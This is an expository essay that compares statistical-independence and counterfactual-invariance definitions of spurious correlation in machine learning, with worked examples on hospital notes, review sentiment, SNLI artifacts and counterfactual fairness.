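# Counterfactual Invariance and Statistical Independence as Definitions of Spurious Correlation

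## Two meanings of "spurious correlation" and the causal terms they need

A spurious correlation is, roughly, an association in data that does not reflect a real connection between two things. The idea comes from statistics, and it has become a practical concern in machine learning because a program that learns from examples will use any pattern that helps it predict them, whether or not the pattern holds elsewhere. Suppose a program has to predict a review's label, positive or negative, from its text. The reviewers like pizza, so "pizza" and "amazing" both appear mostly in positive reviews, such as "the pizza was amazing". Each word is a feature, a measurable part or property of the input, and each on its own helps to predict the label, but the two correlations do not seem alike.

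*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) gives two informal answers. First, it is easy to imagine another group of reviewers who dislike pizza, among whom the correlation would reverse, but much harder to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. Second, replacing "pizza" with "movie" still leaves a positive review ("the movie was amazing"), but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not ("the pizza was greasy").

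Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2021 that, in language tasks, a correlation is spurious whenever a single feature predicts the label by itself. By this definition, the correlations of "pizza" and "amazing" with the label are both spurious. Under a causal definition, a correlation is spurious when changing the feature would leave the label unchanged, so "pizza" is spurious and "amazing" is not. Eisenstein connects the causal definition to the worry about other reviewers, because correlations without a causal basis often fail to carry over to new data. Stating either definition exactly requires terms from probability and causal modelling.

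### Joint distributions and independence

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) describes a medical research centre that wants to detect a diagnosis from doctors' notes. The notes come from several hospitals, which differ in how common the condition is and in how their staff write. A program trained on these notes uses formatting markers to predict the diagnosis, and its accuracy drops at hospitals outside its training data.

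Suppose hospitals A and B have 500 notes each. The feature X is whether the note opens with a standard header, and the label Y is whether the patient has the condition.

| | Condition, header | Condition, no header | No condition, header | No condition, no header |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 360 | 40 | 90 | 10 |
| Hospital B | 10 | 90 | 40 | 360 |

Dividing these counts by 1,000 gives a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of values. All other probabilities follow from it by adding and dividing. Half of the patients have the condition, so $P(Y=1) = 0.5$. Among the 500 notes with a header, 370 belong to patients with the condition, so $P(Y=1 \mid X=1) = 0.74$. Among the 500 notes without a header, 130 belong to patients with the condition, a proportion of 0.26.

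Two variables are marginally independent, written $X \perp Y$, when learning the value of one does not change the probabilities of the other. "Marginally" means ignoring every other variable. Header and condition are not marginally independent. But within hospital A, 360 of the 450 notes with a header and 40 of the 50 without one belong to patients with the condition, a proportion of 0.8 in both groups. In hospital B, the proportion is 0.2 in both groups. Header and condition are therefore conditionally independent given the hospital $H$, written $X \perp Y \mid H$.

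### Seeing and doing

Nothing in the table rules out that headers make people ill. To exclude that, one has to add an account of how the data came about, and a structural causal model is a precise way of writing one down. It consists of equations that compute each variable from its direct causes and a noise term:

$$H := N_H, \qquad Y := f_Y(H, N_Y), \qquad X := f_X(H, N_X)$$

The noise terms N represent everything else that affects a variable, and here they are independent of one another. For example, $N_X$ could be a random number between 0 and 1, and a note would get a header if the number were below 0.9 at hospital A or below 0.1 at hospital B.

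The sign := matters because an ordinary equation has no direction. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, illustrates this with a disease x and a symptom y. Rearranging $y = \beta x + u$ gives $x = (y - u)/\beta$, which a reader could take to mean that the symptom causes the disease. The geneticist Sewall Wright dealt with the problem in the 1920s by drawing arrows from causes to effects next to the equations.

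An intervention, $do(X = x)$, sets a variable to a value from outside. Formally, one replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations alone. This makes the substantive assumption that the other equations still hold after the intervention. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2026), in *Causal Inference*, call this assumption autonomy and point out that it can fail, for instance when giving patients a treatment also changes how they report their symptoms.

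In the hospital example, $do(X=1)$ means that somebody pastes the header onto all 1,000 notes. The equation for Y does not contain X, so the share of patients with the condition stays where it was:

$$P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) = P(Y=1 \mid do(X=0)) = 0.5$$

This differs from the earlier 0.74 because seeing a header is evidence that the note comes from hospital A, where the condition is common, while pasting a header into a note gives no such evidence.

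Observing a variable and intervening on it can also give the same probability. In this model $P(Y=1 \mid H=A)$ and $P(Y=1 \mid do(H=A))$ are both 0.8, because no other variable influences both the choice of hospital and the condition. A variable that influences two others in this way is a confounder. The hospital is a confounder of header and condition, and here it produces all of their association. A confounder can also distort a real effect. Feder and colleagues imagine an online forum that wants to know whether a female profile icon reduces the number of likes a post gets. The default icon is male, only experienced users change it, and experienced users write more popular posts. Posts with a female icon could then get more likes on average even if the icon itself discouraged some readers from liking them.

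### What would have happened to one example

Probabilities with a *do* in them describe a whole population under some policy. A counterfactual is a statement about one case, given what actually happened in it. The remark about "the movie was amazing" was a counterfactual because it concerned what a single review's label would have been.

Wang and colleagues borrow an example that separates the two kinds of question. Someone offers you $10,000 for guessing a coin flip. You guess heads and lose. As a policy, guessing heads is worth as much as guessing tails, so the effect of the intervention is zero. But given that you guessed heads and lost, you would have won $10,000 by guessing tails. To compute this answer from a structural causal model, we keep the noise terms at their actual values (the coin landed tails), replace the equation for the guess, and recompute the result.

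$Y_i(1)$ and $Y_i(0)$ are the outcomes that case $i$ would have with the feature set to 1 and to 0. The individual effect is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$, and the average effect is the mean of the individual effects over the population. For the coin, switching from tails to heads gains $10,000 in half the cases and loses $10,000 in the other half, so the average effect is zero even though no individual effect is zero. Saying that a feature makes no difference on average is therefore much weaker than saying that it makes no difference to any example, as Eisenstein's causal criterion requires.

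It is also harder to check, because one never observes both $Y_i(1)$ and $Y_i(0)$ for the same case. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Randomising the feature gives the average effect but not, in general, the individual effects, because the data never show how the two outcomes are paired within each case.

The same notation works when the text changes. X now stands for the entire text, and Feder and colleagues write $X(z)$ for the note that would have been written if the hospital had been z and the diagnosis had been the same. $f(X(z))$ is what a trained program f would output on that note.

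### Reading independence off a graph

A structural causal model can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation contains it. If the noise terms are independent and the arrows form no cycles, the graph alone shows which independences must hold, whatever the functions are. To find them, one follows each path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and checks whether something blocks it.

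In a chain, such as hospital → house style → header, the path is open until we condition on the middle variable. Once we know the house style, the hospital provides no further information about the header. The same is true of a fork, such as header ← hospital → condition. Conditioning on the hospital blocks this path, which is why the association vanished within each row of the table.

A collider is a common effect of two variables. The path through it is blocked until we condition on the collider or on anything downstream of it, which opens the path. Pearl's illustration is two independent coins and a witness who reports that at least one of them shows tails. Given that report, the chance that the first coin shows tails is 2/3. If we then learn that the second coin shows heads, the chance rises to 1, and if it shows tails, the chance falls to 1/2. The report makes the coins dependent, although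 neither affects the other and they have no common cause.

Selection produces correlations in data sets in the same way, since being in the data set can be a common effect. For example, an editor might print a review only if it is positive or mentions pizza. Even if mentioning pizza is unrelated to the verdict among the reviews submitted, it predicts a negative label among those printed, because every printed review that doesn't mention pizza is positive, while some that do are negative.

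Under the rule called d-separation, two variables are independent if every path between them is blocked. The converse requires a further assumption, called faithfulness or stability, that open paths do not cancel each other exactly. Such a cancellation would make the variables independent in a way the graph does not account for. Wang and colleagues note that, for a given graph, exact cancellations have probability zero if one draws the parameters at random. They add that distributions without a cancellation can come arbitrarily close to ones with it, so the result is less reassuring when one has only a finite sample.

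A second limit is that the chain A → B → C and the fork A ← B → C imply the same single independence, $A \perp C \mid B$, so we cannot tell them apart from independences in observed data. Yet changing A changes C in the chain but not in the fork.

### From Pearson to Simon

The statistician Karl Pearson first used the phrase "spurious correlation" for correlations produced by arithmetic. Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* shows that if two of three independent quantities are divided by the third, the two ratios will correlate because they share a denominator. The correlation is about 0.5 if all three quantities vary equally in proportion to their means. Pearson also applied the word "spurious" to mixtures of groups. *Pearson's Shock*, a lecture slide, quotes the remark that a correlation which appears only when different groups are pooled "may properly be called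 spurious". The table of hospital notes is an example of this second kind.

The causal reading goes back to a 1954 paper by the economist Herbert Simon. Researchers who distrusted a correlation between two variables already had a habit of looking for an earlier third variable and checking whether the correlation survived once they held it fixed. Simon asked what would justify this. Fennell (2005), in *A Philosophical Analysis of Causality in Econometrics*, sets out the model, in which the variables follow one another in time:

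$$z_0 = u_0, \qquad z_1 = a_{10} z_0 + u_1, \qquad z_2 = a_{20} z_0 + a_{21} z_1 + u_2$$

The correlation between $z_1$ and $z_2$ is spurious when $a_{21} = 0$ while $a_{10}$ and $a_{20}$ are not, so that $z_0$ drives both. If the error terms u are uncorrelated, the data determine all the coefficients. With each variable scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and $r_{ij}$ for the correlation of $z_i$ and $z_j$, a little algebra gives

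$$a_{21} = \frac{r_{12} - r_{01} r_{02}}{1 - r_{01}^2}$$

The correlation $r_{12}$ is therefore spurious if it equals the product $r_{01}r_{02}$. In the hospital example, $z_0$ is the hospital, $z_1$ the condition and $z_2$ the header, and each variable takes the value +1 or −1. The correlations are $r_{01} = 0.6$, $r_{02} = 0.8$ and $r_{12} = 0.48$. The product $0.6 \times 0.8$ is also 0.48, so $a_{21}$ is zero.

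Simon concluded that correlation can prove causation, given the time order and uncorrelated errors. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objected that the causal content enters earlier, when one chooses the variables and decides which of them are effects. Fennell also objects that the remaining causal relations might be spurious however many variables one adds. The assumption of uncorrelated errors rules this out, but nobody observes the errors directly. These objections limit what one can infer with Simon's method, but they don't undermine the definition of spurious correlation as "correlation without a direct causal link," which is still the usual one in statistics.

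Machine learning researchers do not always use "spurious" in the causal sense. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 65 papers in a first round of analysis and found very few that used causal theory or a formal causal definition. Researchers mostly called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, failed to generalise, was not what a human would use, or did harm. These criteria can disagree with the causal one. In Bell and Wang's example, the tide correlates with the brightness of the night because both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, so the correlation is spurious in Simon's sense, yet it is stable and quite good for prediction.

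*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) is an exception. It applies the causal reading to AI agents that store and reuse records of past work, where a common cause can shape both what an agent retrieves from memory and which action is correct. Even the word "confounder" does not always mean a common cause. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that most machine-learning papers use it for something else, and recommends "shortcut" for that other use. Some definitions combine both meanings of "spurious". *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, first explains spurious correlations as ones that do not imply causation, then formally defines them as associations between the label and an attribute that is "non-predictive" of it. But in the ordinary statistical sense, an attribute that is associated with the label in the data does predict it there.

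## The statistical definition: no single feature should predict the label

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, set out the statistical definition for tasks that require understanding language. They describe a text as a long list of features with the value 1 or 0, such as whether it contains the word "amazing". A task is a competency problem if all labels are equally probable given any single feature:

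$$P(Y = y \mid X_i) = \frac{1}{k} \quad \text{for every feature } X_i \text{ and every label } y$$

Here $k$ is the number of labels, so the probability is 1/2 when reviews are either positive or negative, and 1/3 when there are three labels. Under this definition, any correlation that breaks this rule is spurious.

The rule is awkward when the labels are not equally common. Suppose that 70% of reviews are positive and that "the" appears just as often in positive reviews as in negative ones. The probability of a positive label given "the" is then 0.7, which breaks the rule even though "the" provides no information about the label. Eisenstein avoids this by requiring independence, $X_i \perp Y$, instead of equal probabilities, and calls this requirement marginally uninformative input features (UIF).

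A marginally uninformative feature can still matter in combination with others. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a training set of four tiny reviews:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words occurs in one positive and one negative review, so no single word predicts the label. The two words in a review together determine its label.

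### From reversible words to spurious correlations

The argument for UIF begins with the fact that context can reverse what any word contributes to a text. People write "amazing" in negated and sarcastic sentences as well as in praise. Eisenstein's restatement adds that such reversals are more common in some data sets than in others. A model trained on reviews with little negation could do well by treating "amazing" as a sign of praise, then do badly where people write "not amazing" more often. Competent readers don't need this shortcut because they work out the verdict from how the words combine. Gardner and colleagues conclude that a model that relies on it has learned about the people who produced the data, not about language, and that all single-word correlations are therefore spurious.

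These premises don't fully support the conclusion. Context can reverse the meaning of "amazing", but it doesn't follow that it does so half of the time, as UIF would require. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" may legitimately go with positive labels in a random collection of real reviews, and that somebody who only wants to classify reviews should use this correlation. But they want to find out whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment. If single words predict the answers, a test cannot distinguish a model that combines words from one that merely counts them. UIF is quite convincing as a rule for designing tests, but much weaker as a prediction about which correlations will fail on new data, since "amazing" will probably remain a positive word there.

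The rule is easiest to accept in natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Knowing only that the pair contains the word "cat" should not help predict the label. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) apply the argument only to this task and to detecting duplicate questions, where they consider it relatively uncontroversial. Dodge and Smith also co-wrote the earlier *Competency Problems*, which made the claim for language understanding in general.

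Negation is a difficult case even there. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". The label is contradiction, and nobody can determine it without knowing whether "not" is there. They call such features necessary and argue that a good model's output should depend on them. This is a good objection to making models ignore single words, but UIF does not require that. In the table above, "not" is uninformative alone and indispensable in combination. Their stronger objection is that UIF does not generally hold for necessary features in real data, because a word that affects the label is uninformative alone only in the unusual case where its effects in different contexts cancel out.

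### How annotators' habits produce artifacts

An artifact is a correlation that arises from how people built a data set. For example, a paid worker asked to write a sentence that contradicts a given one may negate it, so negation words become correlated with the "contradiction" label. Gardner and colleagues model all such habits as rejection sampling. In their model, a person draws an example from an ideal source in which UIF holds. If the example contains a certain word and has the "wrong" label for it, the person discards it with probability $r$ and draws again.

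Suppose $r = 0.2$ for negative reviews that contain "amazing". Of 200 drawn reviews with the word, 100 are positive and 100 negative. The person keeps all the positive ones and 80 of the negative ones, so the share of positive reviews rises to 100/180, or about 0.56. In general it is

$$P(Y = 1 \mid X_i = 1) = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

which goes from 0.5 without any bias to 1 when the person discards every negative case. Nobody claims that annotators actually work like this. Gardner and colleagues defend the model as a first approximation to the result of their habits.

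Collecting more data in the same way does not help, because the share stays at 0.56 while the random variation around it shrinks. Recruiting more annotators helps only to the extent that their habits differ, and it does not remove habits that come from the task's instructions or from how everybody uses a word. Eisenstein thinks "bias and priming effects" are too narrow an explanation, because ordinary differences in how often people negate positive and negative words can also violate UIF.

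### A test for artifacts

To find artifacts, Gardner and colleagues compare the observed share $\hat p$ of a label among the $n$ occurrences of a word with the share $p_0$ that UIF would require:

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}$$

The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, so $z$ is the number of such deviations between the observed share and the ideal one.

They applied the test to SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference. Serrano and colleagues report that "nobody" occurs in 2,368 of its training examples with the label contradiction and in only 13 others. The share is $\hat p = 2368/2381 = 0.9945$, against $p_0 = 1/3$. The denominator is $\sqrt{(1/3)(2/3)/2381} = 0.00966$, and so

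$$z = \frac{0.9945 - 0.3333}{0.00966} \approx 68.4$$

The threshold has to account for the number of words tested. With a vocabulary of 28,000 words, a 1% error rate per word would produce about 280 false alarms in a perfectly balanced data set. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide the 1% by 28,000 (the Bonferroni correction), which raises the threshold to a $z$ of about 4.96.

A very large number of words exceeded it. Gardner and colleagues label some of them in their plot, including "sleeping", "no", "nobody" and "cat" for contradiction, "outdoors", "person" and "animal" for entailment, and "vacation", "competition" and "first" for neutral. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Wu, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) gives values of 102.2 for "outside" and 92.9 for "sleeping" when the words occur in the hypothesis.

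Earlier studies ranked words by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of $\hat p$ divided by the label's overall share. When labels are balanced, this gives the same ranking as $\hat p$, so a word that occurs once ranks at the top. The $z$ test also accounts for frequency. A word that occurs five times, always in contradictions, gets a $z$ of only 3.2, while a word that occurs 90,000 times, 35% of them in entailments, gets 10.6. This is why the common words "for" and "to" have the highest values for the neutral label.

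The drawback is that $z$ mixes the strength of a correlation with the amount of evidence for it. When Gardner and colleagues took a random 24% of SNLI, they found many fewer artifacts, although the sample is no less biased than the whole. Given enough data, any correlation will cross the threshold, even one too weak to matter.

Gardner and colleagues answer that models do pick up the weaker correlations. They gave a language model trained on SNLI a single word as input and left the other sentence empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ and the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher for the high-$z$ words by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, a similar data set with about a hundredth of the examples, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points. The result shows that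 the model learned the correlations, but a model given one word has no other evidence to use, and Gardner and colleagues concede that it may treat the same words differently in full sentences.

### Editing and filtering the data

One way to remove artifacts is to make small changes to existing examples and label them again. Gardner and colleagues calculated when this works. Let $s$ be the probability that the label changes in an edit, and $e$ the probability that the edit added or removed the word in question. Assuming that these are independent of each other and of the words, the positive share among edited texts containing the word is

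$$\frac{1 - r\,(s - es + e/2)}{2 - r}$$

This equals 1/2 in exactly three cases: $r = 0$, $e = 1$ or $s = 1/2$. If $r = 0$, there was no bias to remove, and $e = 1$ would mean inserting every word into every text that lacked it. In practice, therefore, about half of the edits should change the label.

Two existing sets of edits fit this advice. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about paragraphs, the median word had an $s$ of 0.43, and almost no word in the edited questions was still detectably correlated with the label. In the IMDb film reviews, editors had changed the label every time, and the edited reviews had about as many artifacts as the originals. This is probably because editors turn praise into criticism by replacing "amazing" with something like "terrible", which recreates the old pattern in new examples. Such replacements also violate the independence assumptions, which Gardner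 and colleagues admit no human editor could realistically satisfy.

Wu and colleagues instead filtered the data with the $z$ test. They had a language model write new sentence pairs and rejected every pair that contained one of the features most correlated with its label so far. Filtering removed about 85% of the pairs from their initial generator, and applying the filter to SNLI itself left 127,000 of 549,000 examples. In the final data set, which combined filtered old and new pairs, the highest $z$ values fell from over 400 to about 17, still far above the threshold of 4.96.

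### What counts as a feature

The values over 400 belonged to the guess of a separate model that had read only the hypothesis. Wu and colleagues included this guess as a feature, along with word pairs, sentence length and the overlap between the two sentences. UIF clearly needs some limit on what counts as a feature, because in any task that a reader can solve from the text, the correct answer is itself a property of the text and predicts the label perfectly.

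Gardner and colleagues call the choice of simple features "somewhat arbitrary" but regard single words as uncontroversial. Eisenstein considers bytes, phonemes, word fragments, words, phrases and sentences, and finds UIF more intuitive for the smaller units. The choice matters most for languages that build complex meanings into one word, because a rule about single words would then cover meanings that English expresses in phrases.

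Gardner and colleagues went beyond single words in a second data set, the English Web Treebank. The task was to decide whether a phrase belongs to the verb, as in "We ate spaghetti with forks", or to the noun, as in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs". Their features were pairs of a verb and a preposition, such as "go" and "for", and many pairs were above or close to a threshold of 1.96. But they made exceptions for some pairs with extreme label shares. For example, they did not count the correlation for "have" and "of" as an artifact, because "of" can attach to "have" only in archaic or idiosyncratic constructions. This is sensible, but it relies on a judgement about English grammar that cannot be derived from the statistic.

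### How far balancing can go

Schwartz and Stanovsky extend the argument from single words to combinations. A model could learn their four reviews by memorising word pairs, but it would then treat "very good" as praise even in "not very good". If reversibility makes single words spurious, it also makes pairs and longer phrases spurious.

Balancing combinations of features as well eventually leaves nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky give the example of the exclusive-or function, whose label is 1 when exactly one of two features is present. Each feature alone is uninformative. Making the pairs uninformative too requires adding every input again with the opposite label, so the inputs no longer predict the label. Balancing all combinations up to the length of the longest text has the same effect on any collection of texts. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree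 of balancing would remove all the spurious correlations and keep the useful ones.

Serrano and colleagues encountered the problem in practice. They weighted the training examples so that the labels would be as even as possible for every word with at least 100 occurrences. This reduced the overall single-word correlations in three of four data sets, but it strengthened correlations between word pairs and certain labels. They concluded that reducing both kinds at once is "likely not feasible". (Models trained on the reweighted data also kept much of their bias.)

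Eisenstein reaches a similar conclusion from the way grammars generate sentences. Even in a toy grammar for reviews with three parts, UIF holds in full only if several probabilities take exactly the right values. A larger grammar adds more such conditions, which makes full UIF "vanishingly rare". UIF could still serve as an ideal for tests, since Gardner and colleagues never expected ordinary text to satisfy it. But because nearly every feature violates UIF, it can't identify the correlations likely to cause trouble. Eisenstein thinks identifying them requires knowledge of the task.

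### Whether balance is desirable

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that perfect balance is desirable. Writers leave most context unstated, and readers fill it in with default assumptions. Someone who asked in 2022 who the US president was, without mentioning a year or a television series, wanted to hear "Joe Biden". People are usually happy to receive a gift, although one can invent a story in which they aren't. A model trained on data without such regularities would lack these defaults. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, such as links between gender and profession, which they want models to unlearn. They also accept that partial balancing can improve performance on new data.

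Instead of further balancing, they propose training on more texts with negation, sarcasm, humour and metaphor, so that models learn how context changes meaning. They would also let models abstain or ask for more information. Their example is "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could begin a positive or a negative review. A model trained on film reviews called it positive with 99.99% confidence, and "great" or "surprise" was among the three most influential words under each of three methods of analysis. Letting models abstain is in tension with their defence of defaults, because a model that always abstained when unsure would never use a default. They acknowledge that recognising when an educated guess is reasonable remains an open problem. Finally, they suggest replacing large labelled training sets with a handful of examples, which would expose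 a model to fewer artifacts, though it may still learn some from its general training text.

### Later uses of the criterion

Models that need few or no labelled examples still need benchmarks, and researchers have since used UIF to check those benchmarks. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) notes that the $z$ test covers only individual features. To detect combinations as well, it instead uses simple classifiers that try to predict a benchmark's answers from the single words and word pairs in its questions. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) still searches for word pairs that predict a label but ranks them by a measure that reduces the influence of frequency. Each of its top 15 pairs for contradiction had a conditional probability above 0.85. Very common words had also caused problems with the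 $z$ test, and Serrano and colleagues excluded them from their evaluation. *Judging by the Cover* (2026), on removing surface clues from benchmarks of truthfulness, also cites *Competency Problems*.

Benchmark builders can also try to keep such correlations out from the start. *ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) is a multiple-choice test of whether language models can infer what a character in a conversation thinks or feels. Handwritten wrong options tend to be shorter than correct ones, so a model could guess from length alone. Shinoda and colleagues therefore drew the three wrong options for each question at random from the same character's other thoughts in that conversation. Each thought is then the right answer to one question and, on average, a wrong option in three others, so its wording should not predict whether it is correct.

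## The causal definition: what should stay the same when a feature is changed

One can check UIF by counting words and labels in a data set. The causal definition, counterfactual invariance, concerns what would have happened if a text had been different, so it requires a causal model as well. Researchers use the term both when changing a feature would not change the true label and when changing an attribute of the input would not change a trained model's output.

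### Labels and models

Eisenstein applies the term to labels. If $Y_i(x)$ is the label that example $i$ would have with the feature set to $x$, the label is invariant to the feature when

$$Y_i(x) = Y_i(x') \quad \text{for every example } i \text{ and all values } x, x'$$

In Eisenstein's model of short reviews, a sentence consists of a subject $X_1$ ("the pizza"), a verb phrase $X_2$ ("was") and an adjective phrase $X_3$ ("amazing"). The sentiment is $Y := f_Y(X_2, X_3, N_Y)$, which doesn't include $X_1$, so replacing "the pizza" with "the movie" cannot change the label of any review.

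This model treats the text as the cause of the label, which fits an annotator who reads a review and then decides on its sentiment. But if a writer starts with a verdict and then finds words for it, editing a word afterwards cannot change the verdict, so the label is trivially invariant to every word. For such cases, Eisenstein suggests asking instead whether the feature would stay the same if the label changed.

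Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, apply the term to models. They start from stress tests, in which somebody edits a text and checks whether the model's output changes, for example by turning "tasty Mexican food" into "tasty Indian food". Let $Z$ be an attribute and $X(z)$ the text that would have existed with $Z = z$, "leaving all else fixed". A model $f$ is invariant to $Z$ if

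$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

except perhaps in a set of cases with probability zero. $Z$ doesn't have to be a word. It can be something that influenced the text, such as the genre of the film under review.

This definition does not use the true label, so a useless model that labels every review positive still satisfies it for every attribute, including the presence of the word "amazing". Invariance is therefore desirable only for attributes that should not affect the prediction, and an analyst has to decide which those are. Feder and colleagues describe $Z$ as a property that an analyst believes to be causally irrelevant to the label. They also distinguish invariance tests from sensitivity tests, which check that the output flips after a small edit that should flip the label. The always-positive model fails every sensitivity test because its output never changes.

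The analyst's judgement usually rests on a belief about label invariance, but it can also rest on an ethical view. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed that a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different demographic group. In one of their examples, prejudiced employers refuse to hire people of a certain race, who then default on loans more often because they are unemployed. Race therefore affects the true label, which is whether someone defaults, but Kusner and colleagues still don't want a lender's decisions to depend on it.

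Hiding an attribute from a model does not make the model invariant to it. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer in a world where aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one race also like red cars, but they are no more aggressive than others. Suppose the preference for red is $X = A + U$, where $A$ is race (0 or 1) and $U$ is aggressiveness. An insurer who looks only at $X$ charges people with $A = 1$ more, because changing $A$ from 0 to 1 raises $X$ by 1. An insurer who also knows $A$ can remove the effect of race by basing the premium on $X - A$, which equals $U$. In a linear model like this one, ordinary regression on $X$ and $A$ finds that combination.

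### How strict the equality is

The definitions above require equality in every single case. Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, require only equal probabilities among cases that share some observed facts $W = w$:

$$P(Y(z) = y \mid W = w) = P(Y(z') = y \mid W = w)$$

$Y$ can be a true label or a model's output. To compute each side of the condition from a structural causal model, one keeps only the noise values compatible with $W = w$, sets $Z$ to $z$ or $z'$, and finds the resulting distribution of $Y$. Many cases may be compatible with the same observations, so the condition describes a subgroup rather than a single case. Quinzan and colleagues consider single cases too fine-grained for their setting. If $W$ is empty, the condition reduces to $Y$ having the same distribution under $do(Z=z)$ and $do(Z=z')$.

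Equality of averages, $E[Y(z)] = E[Y(z')]$, is weaker still. Suppose reviewers in a calm mood would give every film three stars, and reviewers in an excited mood would give one or five stars equally often. The average is three stars in both moods, but the distributions differ. For a label that is either 0 or 1, the average is the probability of a 1, so equal averages and equal distributions are equivalent.

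*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives an example in which changing $Z$ always changes the value of $Y$ but never its distribution. $Z$ and $U$ are independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, and $Y := Z \oplus U$, where $\oplus$ (exclusive or) gives 1 if exactly one of the two coins is 1, and 0 otherwise.

| | $Y$ with $Z$ set to 0 | $Y$ with $Z$ set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
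| $U = 0$ | 0 | 1 |
| $U = 1$ | 1 | 0 |

Both columns contain one 0 and one 1, so $P(Y=1)$ is 1/2 whichever value we give $Z$. But the two entries in each row differ, so $P(Y(0) = Y(1)) = 0$. The bet on a coin flip had the same structure, with $Z$ as the guess and $U$ as the coin.

Fawkes and Evans prove that invariance in every case implies equal distributions, whatever one conditions on. The converse holds only if one conditions on the outcome $Y$ itself. To see why, suppose we observed $Z = 1$ and $Y = 1$. Then $U$ must have been 0, so $Y$ would have been 0 if $Z$ had been 0. Given these observations, $Y(1)$ is certainly 1 and $Y(0)$ is certainly 0, so their distributions differ, which shows that invariance fails.

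This argument uses the actual values of both $Z$ and $Y$. Fawkes and Evans's definition always conditions on $Z$, whereas Quinzan and colleagues make this optional. If we know only that $Y = 1$, then $U$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and setting $Z$ to either value gives $Y = 1$ half of the time. The exclusive-or example would then count as invariant given $Y$, even though changing $Z$ flips every outcome.

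The strict and distributional conditions differ less for trained models. A deterministic model computes its output from the input, so conditioning on the whole input also fixes the output. Fawkes and Evans conclude that the two conditions are equivalent for models when conditioning on the input, and that the fairness criterion of Kusner and colleagues is equivalent to the definition of Veitch and colleagues.

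For labels, experiments generally cannot confirm the strict condition because they do not reveal individual effects. A randomised experiment on $Z$ could not distinguish $Y := Z \oplus U$ from $Y := U$, where $Z$ has no effect. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) points out more generally that even randomised experiments cannot falsify many counterfactual statements, and proposes that analysts choose their counterfactual assumptions separately from the testable part of a causal model. A trained model is easier to examine because one can run it on two texts, but it is hard to know what the second text, $X(z')$, would have been.

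### Invariance despite a causal path

One might expect $Y$ to be invariant to $Z$ exactly when no causal path leads from $Z$ to $Y$. Kusner and colleagues show that the absence of such a path is sufficient. It isn't necessary, as another example from Fawkes and Evans shows:

$$Z := N_Z, \qquad X := 2Z + N_X, \qquad Y := \mathbb{1}\{X \text{ is even}\} + N_Y$$

The noise terms are again fair coins with values 0 and 1, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The graph is $Z \to X \to Y$. Setting $Z$ to 1 instead of 0 changes $X$ from 0 to 2 if $N_X = 0$, and from 1 to 3 if $N_X = 1$. Adding 2 doesn't change whether $X$ is even or odd, so $Y$ stays the same in every case. Strict invariance rules out only one arrow, a direct one from $Z$ to $Y$.

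Such examples are rare. Fawkes and Evans prove that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables (the exceptions, like exact cancellations, have probability zero), a function is invariant to $Z$ only if it uses no input that $Z$ influences. If $Z$ influences every input, only constant functions are invariant. This makes invariance difficult to use as a fairness criterion, since many researchers think that almost everything about a person depends on attributes such as race or sex.

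The result is less discouraging than it sounds because it concerns exact invariance. Suppose $Z$ added 3 instead of 2 to $X$ in one case in a thousand. $Y$ would change only in those cases, so it would no longer be strictly invariant, but few people would mind. In practice, knowing how often a model's output changes is probably more useful than knowing whether it ever does.

### Dividing the input into parts

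To find out what an invariant model may use, one could list everything in a text that matters, such as topic, tone and writing quality, and draw a causal graph of it all. Veitch and colleagues consider this hopeless for real text. They instead divide the input $X$ into three parts according to their causal relations with the attribute and the label:

- $X_Z^{\perp}$, the part that $Z$ does not influence
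- $X_Y^{\perp}$, the part that has no causal connection with $Y$
- $X_{Y \wedge Z}$, the part that is connected with both

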